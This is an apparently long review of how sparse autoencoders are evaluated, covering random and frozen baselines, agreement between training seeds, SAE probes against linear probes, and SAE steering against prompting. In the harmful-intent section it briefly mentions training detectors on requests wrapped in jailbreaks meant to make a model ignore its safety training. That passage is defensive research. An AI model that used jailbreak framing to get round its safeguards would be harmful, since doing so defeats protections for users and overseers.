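The idea for the soft-frozen baseline came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5 per cent of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most dictionary vectors had turned only a little from their random starting directions. After 10 per cent, explained variance was 0.82 and the vectors were still fairly close to those directions.

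Korznikov and colleagues call this "lazy training", a term from the theory of very wide neural networks, which can fit data through tiny changes to a huge number of weights. They hypothesize that an SAE gets most of its reconstruction quality by selecting well from nearly random vectors and adjusting them slightly, without needing to discover new directions. They do not claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

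The measurements cover only the first tenth of training, so they don't show how far the vectors turn by the end. The soft-frozen version of the same design finished with an explained variance of 0.79, about what the ordinary SAE had reached after 5 per cent of training. It may therefore behave much like an ordinary SAE whose training was stopped early. If so, its editing score would suggest that editing improves early in training and then levels off.

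Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found evidence that the dictionary keeps changing long after reconstruction stops improving. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but TopK dictionaries trained from different random seeds continued to become more alike for more than 1,000 epochs. If this also holds for larger models, lazy training describes only an early phase, and researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off are stopping too soon.

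Korznikov and colleagues write that their findings are a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The abstract of their November version still concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, instead concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments on real activations support only this narrower conclusion, because nobody knows the true features of those activations.

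For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and comparing the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict. A design that clearly beat the baselines would be stronger evidence of feature learning.

### Where training wins clearly

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses the Frozen Decoder in this way on satellite data. Models such as AlphaEarth summarize a year of satellite images of each 10-metre pixel as a short list of numbers. The researchers trained SAEs on these lists, using 1,024 latents, of which 16 were active on average.

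Learning the dictionary greatly improved reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs left 2.7 per cent of the variance unexplained and the Frozen Decoder left 22 per cent. On a second model, Tessera, the figures were 8.4 and 47 per cent. The Frozen Decoder still did better on AlphaEarth than the first 16 principal components, the best fixed set of 16 directions, which left 30 per cent unexplained. Choosing 16 of 1,024 vectors separately for each pixel works well even when the vectors are random.

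Training the decoder made almost no difference to how specific the latents were. The researchers used maps to define 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, and counted how many groups each latent could detect. In the trained Matryoshka SAE, 88 per cent of the latents detected at most one group, compared with 89 per cent in the Frozen Decoder. A typical dimension of the original AlphaEarth data detected 12 groups.

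Benson and colleagues explain the tie by sparsity. They count a latent as detecting a concept if its AUROC is at least 0.65. For a latent that is simply on or off, the AUROC is

0.5 + (share of concept pixels where it is on − share of other pixels where it is on) / 2.

A latent reaches 0.65 only if the two shares differ by at least 0.3. But the average latent is on for only 16 of every 1,024 pixels (1.6 per cent), so most latents detect no group. In the trained SAE, 80 per cent detected none and only 8 per cent detected exactly one. A latent can therefore pass this test of specificity because it is rarely on.

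A trained SAE also clearly outperforms a random one in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which uses SAE latents to match terms between knowledge bases or languages. For comparison, the paper replaces the trained encoder with a random one that has the same 131,072 latents and the same sparsity. Both versions give rare latents more weight. They are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On biomedical vocabularies, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one. The random version did worse than the original activations in every comparison.

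The criteria were set before this control was run. If the random version had scored within noise of the trained one on at least 8 of 16 comparisons, the paper would have attributed its results to sparsity and rarity weighting instead of learned features. As in sparse probing, the score depends on the latents' activity, but this task uses many latents at once, so a few chance matches among thousands are not enough for a high score.

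### Agreement between random seeds

Researchers can also test an SAE by training it twice from different random starting weights. If the dictionary vectors correspond to real features, both runs should produce many of the same vectors. Two Frozen Decoders would fail this test by design, since their dictionaries are unrelated. According to Chanin, earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30 per cent of an SAE's features reappear in another run.

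Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report this agreement alongside reconstruction. The paper's earlier version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), reports that suitable designs and training can produce high agreement, for example with TopK.

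A raw agreement score is hard to interpret. A common score takes each dictionary vector from one run, finds its highest cosine similarity with any vector from the other run, and averages these values. Even two random dictionaries score above zero, because the best match among thousands of vectors is somewhat close by chance. This chance level, called the score's null, depends on the number of dimensions and vectors.

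Liu calculated the null mathematically, to within 0.03 per cent of simulated values, and reported agreement as a multiple of the null. In the arithmetic transformer, agreement eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the null, so the null must be about 0.30. A score of 0.30 would therefore be no better than chance for two SAEs with 128-dimensional inputs, but far above chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of all tested sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null with enough training.

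*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also finds that reconstruction can appear to have converged while agreement is within 1.5 per cent of the null. Longer training made the dictionaries more alike, but agreement in the latents' activity and effects lagged behind. Liu also found that restarting latents that had become inactive briefly raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below the level without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have been misleading, because the high agreement had nothing to do with learned structure.

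Other studies estimate the chance level by shuffling or random matching. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) summarizes each latent of a model for hospital data by three clinical variables. Of the latents matched between seeds, 77 per cent shared at least two of these variables, compared with 1.2 per cent at random.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in another run. In three settings with SAEs on image models, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. When the researchers shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. They note that this control changes only the matching, so it does not isolate what dictionary learning contributed.

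Latents that don't match across seeds may still capture structure that the runs share. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they occupied similar low-dimensional subspaces in every run. For example, two runs may find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of vectors.

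High agreement between seeds shows that an SAE's result is stable, but it doesn't prove that the result reflects learned computation. An SAE fitted to an untrained transformer might find the same single-token latents with every seed, because the structure that produces them is in the text. Comparing seeds therefore complements the untrained-model control but can't replace it.

### Random latents in a volatility forecast

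Reproducible latents may also have little to do with what a network computes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* tests this on a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. The options are on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and the data cover 45 trading sessions. Finance has names for many of the relevant quantities, so the researchers could specify in advance which concepts to look for.

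The standard analysis found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, including interest rates, the price of the fund, and moneyness (how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price). Linear probes on the SAE's latents also predicted four quantities unrelated to moneyness, explaining 27 to 49 per cent of their variance on new data.

The researchers then changed individual latents and measured the effect on the forecast, using the same change to randomly selected latents as a baseline. Changing a moneyness latent had 4.49 times the effect of its baseline. For each of the other four families, the effect was no larger than the baseline. Moneyness also interacted with an earlier measure of skew, a pattern in option prices, more strongly than random pairs of latents did (p = 0.03).

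Without the random latents as a comparison, any nonzero effect on the forecast could have been mistaken for evidence that the network uses a concept. The latents for the other four families reappeared across seeds and may still describe the inputs correctly, but this test gives no evidence that the forecast depends on them more than on random latents.

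## Linear probes against sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have no list of true features and no fully reliable scores, but they can still test SAEs on a task that people already want done and compare them with the standard tool. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make at least one such task easier.

Two studies in 2025 compared sparse autoencoder features with linear probes, the standard tool for detecting a given concept in a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 113 datasets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a single safety task in more detail. Linear probes generally performed better in both studies, which are not fully independent because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

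Smith and colleagues looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. Detecting concepts is also useful in itself. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes some form of linear probing as the baseline approach for monitoring a model through its activations.

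The DeepMind group also showed how an average auto-interpretability score can mislead. In an SAE with 100,000 latents, 99,000 might each be active on one particular pair of words and score a perfect 1, while the other 1,000 are active on every token, do all the reconstruction and score 0.5, which is chance level. The average score is 0.995, but on any given token the 1,000 meaningless latents are all active, along with at most one meaningful latent. Weighting each latent by how often it is active lowers the average to about 0.50. The group recommends reporting this weighted average as well.

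### Why a sparse probe might win

An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. With plenty of labelled examples, a probe on the raw activations should therefore be hard to beat. The argument for SAEs is that probes on their latents could do better when the examples are few or misleading.

An activation vector in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe has 3,584 weights to learn. With only 20 labelled examples, a huge number of weight settings fit perfectly, and many of them rely on chance patterns in those examples. A probe that uses only 16 latents is far less able to fit such patterns. If a few of those latents represent the right concept, the probe should generalize better.

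This assumes that the SAE has latents for the relevant concepts and that having fewer weights helps more than the SAE's loss of information hurts.

### The datasets and the probes

Each of the 113 datasets is a yes-or-no classification task on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. One task is to tell whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and another is to tell whether a tweet is happy. Others are much harder, such as telling whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically implies another.

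Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They used published SAEs trained by other researchers. The Gemma SAEs used JumpReLU and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents, and the Llama SAE used TopK. All the probes in the main comparison used only the activations at the last token of the text.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers computed each latent's average activation on the positive and on the negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose two averages differed most and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on them.

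They gave the raw activations to five baseline methods:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

The researchers scored every probe by its AUROC. They had ten settings to choose from for each of the five methods. Plain logistic regression was most often the best method.

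### Choosing with and without SAE probes

The researchers call their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who trains probes with several methods and uses whichever scores highest on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this choice. They record the chosen probe's score on separate test data, then add SAE probes to the collection and repeat the procedure. The change in test score measures the benefit of having access to SAEs.

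Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. Without SAEs, the practitioner chooses logistic regression and gets 0.88. With SAEs, the practitioner chooses the SAE probe for its higher validation score and gets 0.86, which is 0.02 lower.

This is fairer than comparing a favoured method with a single baseline, because that baseline may suit the dataset badly, and a practitioner would then have tried something else. It also prevents a common mistake. A researcher who trains dozens of SAE probes and reports the best test score will often beat a single baseline by luck, since the maximum of many noisy scores is usually too high.

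The procedure can also hurt SAEs, because every additional SAE probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also compared test scores directly, and SAE probes still lost on average. They picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which slightly favored the baselines. They also used test scores under normal conditions to decide which SAEs to use, which slightly favored the SAEs.

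### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

The group started with normal conditions and then tried four harder ones in which it expected SAEs to have an advantage.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | With and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower with them |
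| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples, in 19 steps | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped, in 11 steps | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain at any noise level |
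| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often generalized worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a practitioner could not have used it to choose a method. These conditions therefore needed a direct comparison. The group repeated four conditions on Llama and found similar results, although SAEs did better on a few datasets.

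The procedure selected SAE probes fairly often, on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. This is weak evidence of their quality because, with very few training examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe.

The covariate shift tests show most clearly why SAE probes failed. In one task, probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and tested on French text. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent depended heavily on the English words, although it had looked like a latent for living rooms in general.

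The group also tested whether the probes were relying on irrelevant latents. A language model ranked eight latents per task by relevance, using their descriptions, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The descriptions were also an imperfect guide. On the French texts, the latent ranked last, described as being about laboratory equipment, scored 0.648, slightly higher than the "living room" latent.

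### Advantages that disappeared

Several results initially favoured SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they found a stronger baseline.

On very noisy datasets, SAE probes seemed to beat the baselines when compared by best test score. But choosing between them by validation score did not reliably pick the better one, so the wins were probably luck.

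SAE probes also appeared to gain an advantage from using more than the last token. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a dataset about biological weapons. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the same approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent.

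But the baseline still read only the last token. The Anthropic group had given its baseline the whole text, by taking the maximum of each activation dimension over all tokens. That works poorly, because a single dimension of the activations usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. If xₜ is the activation vector at token t, their probe computes

Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where the weights aₜ are proportional to exp(q · xₜ) and add up to 1.

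The probe learns both vectors, with q determining which tokens count and v determining what the probe reads from them. With this baseline included, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60 datasets for this experiment. In either case, the rise and fall depend on only a few datasets. The better baseline removed most, but not all, of the SAEs' gain in win rate over the last-token comparison.

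SAEs also seemed especially good at finding faults in datasets, but an ordinary probe later revealed one of the same faults. On the task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, one SAE latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. When they later ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the tokens with the highest probe output were also mostly punctuation.

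A second case concerned CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent was active on sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Ordinary logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences.

The single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences alone. This is not very impressive, because a classifier that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, and random guessing would get half of them right. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

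The SAE did make these faults easier to find, because public tools already provide descriptions of its latents. The researchers also expect their method with ordinary probes to miss a misleading clue that is only the second or third most important, because a single probe gives one combined direction and can't be separated into latents as an SAE probe can. In one case, a latent described as being about mathematical notation had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three different news-topic tasks. The researchers attribute this to text length, which would make those three datasets poor tests of any probe.

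Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted a probe that detects harmful requests to a chatbot, even when users disguise them in new ways. They expected sparse probes to do well because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

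They trained the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained.

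The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and new harmless disguises, such as asking for the text in capitals. The dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

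They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every dimension, so having too few latents could not explain any drop in its score. The next table shows how much lower it scored than the probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
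| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These appear to be differences in AUROC. If so, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 out of distribution, which means it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of 20 pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. So the SAE discards information that hardly matters on familiar data but matters a good deal on unfamiliar data.

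One possible reason for the gap was that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong text. The group had trained them on the chat model's activations, but using web text formatted as user messages instead of real conversations. It therefore trained new SAEs on chats from scratch and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chats. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Several variations, such as resetting some latents before fine-tuning, made no clear difference.

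A commercial result also suggests that SAEs suited to the task can do better. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained SAEs for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information in text. It reports that SAE probes, which Rakuten deployed, outperformed other methods on non-English text and under label noise, where Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage. However, Goodfire is describing its own product, and its most striking figure, 96 per cent against 51, comes from comparing probes on a model's activations with the same model's judgement when asked, not from comparing SAEs with linear probes.

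The DeepMind experiment may understate the usefulness of SAEs in one respect. Early on, the researchers noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two training sets very well, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and similar clues, which also improved the linear probe. Without the SAE they might never have noticed the problem, although Kantamneni and colleagues' method of examining an ordinary probe might also have revealed it.

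### The decision to do less SAE research

After these results, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". It planned to work on other topics, such as comparing the internals of different models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and wrote that they were not useless, but that the field had probably invested too much in them.

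The probing experiment alone would not have led to this decision. Other groups had reported negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering. SAEs also had known defects, such as latents that fail to activate on some instances of their concept. The few successes against proper baselines were mostly on narrow tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform the baselines.

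Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that it tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalize better than an ordinary probe.

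A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives more specific reasons why a perfect SAE could lose. The model may not represent the concept at the single layer used for all 113 tasks, or the concept may be made up of more small features than a sparse probe is allowed to use. In both cases, an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of directions weakly related to the concept. In reply, one participant agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

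A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people care about harmful intent, so if linear probes find it and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs, whatever the reason. This is a fair standard for choosing a tool, but it doesn't settle whether the latents are the model's features, because "harmful intent" as the datasets define it may not be one of the model's own concepts.

Artificial data can separate the two questions, because the concepts to detect are the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A mismatch between human concepts and the model's can't explain this gap, so at least part of it comes from the SAEs. But the probes had a correct label for every feature, which nobody could provide for a real language model.

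*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes some of the trouble to the encoder. Its toy example has three features, two of which are active at a time. The training data pair the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct codes failed on the missing pair. Sparse coding, which uses a slower encoder, recovered all three features.

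Linear probes also failed on new combinations in these experiments. When there are more feature directions than dimensions, some directions are combinations of others, and no linear probe can respond to such a direction without also responding to at least one of the directions that make it up. Coates and Ng also found in 2011 that a better encoder could matter more than a better dictionary. But on real activations, where the true features are unknown, the paper can only test whether sparse coding is practical at that scale and whether it helps.

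### Concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the disagreement about SAEs comes from confusing two kinds of task. In probing and steering, the researcher chooses a concept in advance and the method detects or manipulates it. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when asking which properties of a headline make people click on it. The answer might be a familiar concept such as surprise, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was relevant.

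The best comparative evidence they cite is an earlier study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses from text. Movva's team trained an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarize a whole text. The team then selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks.

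According to Peng and colleagues, this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines did, and human raters found them more helpful. The baselines included applying the same procedure to the embeddings without an SAE, asking a language model for hypotheses, topic models (which group words that often occur together) and counts of short phrases. These are strong baselines, and SAEs did worse than baselines of this kind in probing.

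An SAE latent can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it a poor detector. A latent that misses a third of the relevant headlines may still suggest the right hypothesis, which a researcher can then test without the SAE by labeling the texts for that concept directly. A probe built on the latent would still miss those headlines.

However, the argument comes partly from the people who developed the method, since Movva and several colleagues wrote both papers. Peng and colleagues also don't list an SAE with random weights among the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs were not far behind trained ones in sparse probing, so some of their latents would probably predict an outcome too. Comparing hypotheses from a frozen SAE with those from a trained one would show how much the learned dictionary contributes. The method finds patterns in texts, which is useful to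 a social scientist but is not evidence about how a language model works.

Evidence about the models themselves is more mixed. Peng and colleagues cite work from Anthropic in which a model was writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", although the model didn't write "rabbit" until the end of the second line. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. It's hard to see how a researcher could have trained a probe for this without already suspecting it. The example shows what the method can find, but it doesn't measure the method against another one.

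When researchers tried other methods, some of the tasks SAEs had succeeded at turned out to be easier than they had looked. Marks gives two examples from his own work. In an auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. In another task, the researchers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations, but deleting gendered words from the text also did well.

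Marks still thinks the second task shows where interpretability could be useful. The researchers knew which concept they wanted to remove, but their method didn't need labelled data that isolated it. This case falls between Peng and colleagues' two categories, because the concept is known but no probe for it is available. Marks estimates that only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems. Another participant in the discussion accepted that SAEs can suggest hypotheses, but was unsure whether they do so better than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training beforehand.

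*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared a linear probe with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same activations. The probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for this task. But the SAE found separate latents for two kinds of detector activity, "clean" and "auxiliary", without labels. Principal component analysis, a simple baseline that also works without labels, found the same structure but merged the two kinds into a single direction.

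## Prompting and mean differences against sparse autoencoder steering

A probe only reads a model's activations. Steering changes them, so it tests whether a latent's dictionary vector affects what the model writes. To steer with an SAE, a researcher picks a latent and adds a multiple of its dictionary vector d to the activations h while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αd.

Steering has no effect if the strength α is too small, and the text degenerates into repetition if α is too large. The obvious alternative is to ask the model for the concept in the prompt.

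An early result on one narrow task favoured SAEs. A 2024 workshop paper by Aleksandar Makelov, cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), reported that SAE features matched supervised ones for steering on indirect object identification. In this task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul gave the bill to" with "Anna". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had used the task as a test because earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Researchers could therefore build a supervised dictionary for properties such as the order of the names.

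Not every SAE matched the supervised dictionary. *SAGE* (2024) compares a supervised dictionary with two SAEs on the same task. Edits with the supervised dictionary succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but for some properties, editing even 16 SAE latents hardly changed the model's predictions.

### The two tasks in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on a much wider range of concepts, drawn from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE latents. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B, and used the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

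For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. These 144 training examples cost less than one cent, so SAEs save very little money here by not needing labelled data.

The first task, scored by AUROC, is to detect whether a text contains the concept. Some texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense.

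In the second task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method steers it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant response that barely mentions the bridge gets ratings of 1, 2 and 2 and a score of 1.5. One that only repeats the word "bridge" scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

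### The difference-in-means vector

The simplest steering vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept).

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Two tokens from texts with the concept have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two tokens from other texts have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1.

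To detect the concept, one takes the dot product of each activation with this vector. The first two tokens give 6.4 and 9.2 and the other two give 3.0 and 2.6, so a threshold of 5 separates them. To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation instead. With a strength of 5, (1, 3) becomes (4, 7), which has a dot product of 8.0, well above the threshold.

The vector also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using a close variant of the method on ten AxBench concepts. When about 90 per cent of the training examples shared one topic, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. AxBench may have a milder form of this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the others.

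### The scores

Wu and colleagues also tested several kinds of finetuning. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. Their own method, ReFT-r1, uses gradient descent to train one vector per concept, both to detect the concept and to make responses that contain it more likely.

For the SAE, they used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. A second version used the latent that best separated the training texts. The table gives detection scores averaged over the four places, then the steering scores for each.

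| Method | Detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
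| SAE, by description | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, by detection | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting steers best in three of the four model layers tested and practically ties with LoReFT in the fourth. The difference in means scores higher than the SAE in all four, but both score very low on a scale that goes up to 2. In layer 31 of the larger model, the difference in means beats the SAE on only 52 per cent of the concepts, counting ties as half a win.

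The table has no row for an unsteered model, which would be a useful baseline because some concepts turn up in ordinary answers. Xenos and colleagues later included one in their version of the benchmark, which used a different judge. Unsteered Gemma-2-9B scored 0.17, about the same as the SAEs in this table. If the two scales are roughly comparable, SAE steering may have achieved almost nothing on average.

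On detection, choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. So some latent often detected the concept well, but it wasn't the one with the matching description. This is still weak evidence for SAEs, because a classifier that only counts the words in the text scored 0.914 without using the model's activations.

The better detectors were not better at steering. Latents chosen for detection performance steered slightly worse on average than latents chosen by description. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than either set of latents.

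### Which latents to steer with

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions partly explained the SAEs' low scores, since Neuronpedia's descriptions often mention a single token and miss more abstract concepts. Taking the concepts from these descriptions guarantees that each one has a latent, which should help SAEs. But a wrong description lowers only the SAE's score, because the other methods are trained on texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the description.

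In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a different explanation. Researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

To measure both properties, they first multiplied each latent's dictionary vector by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that the vector promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They measured how much more probable the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became, with a small adjustment for its rank.

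One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in late layers. Few latents scored high on both. The group then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

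| Latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

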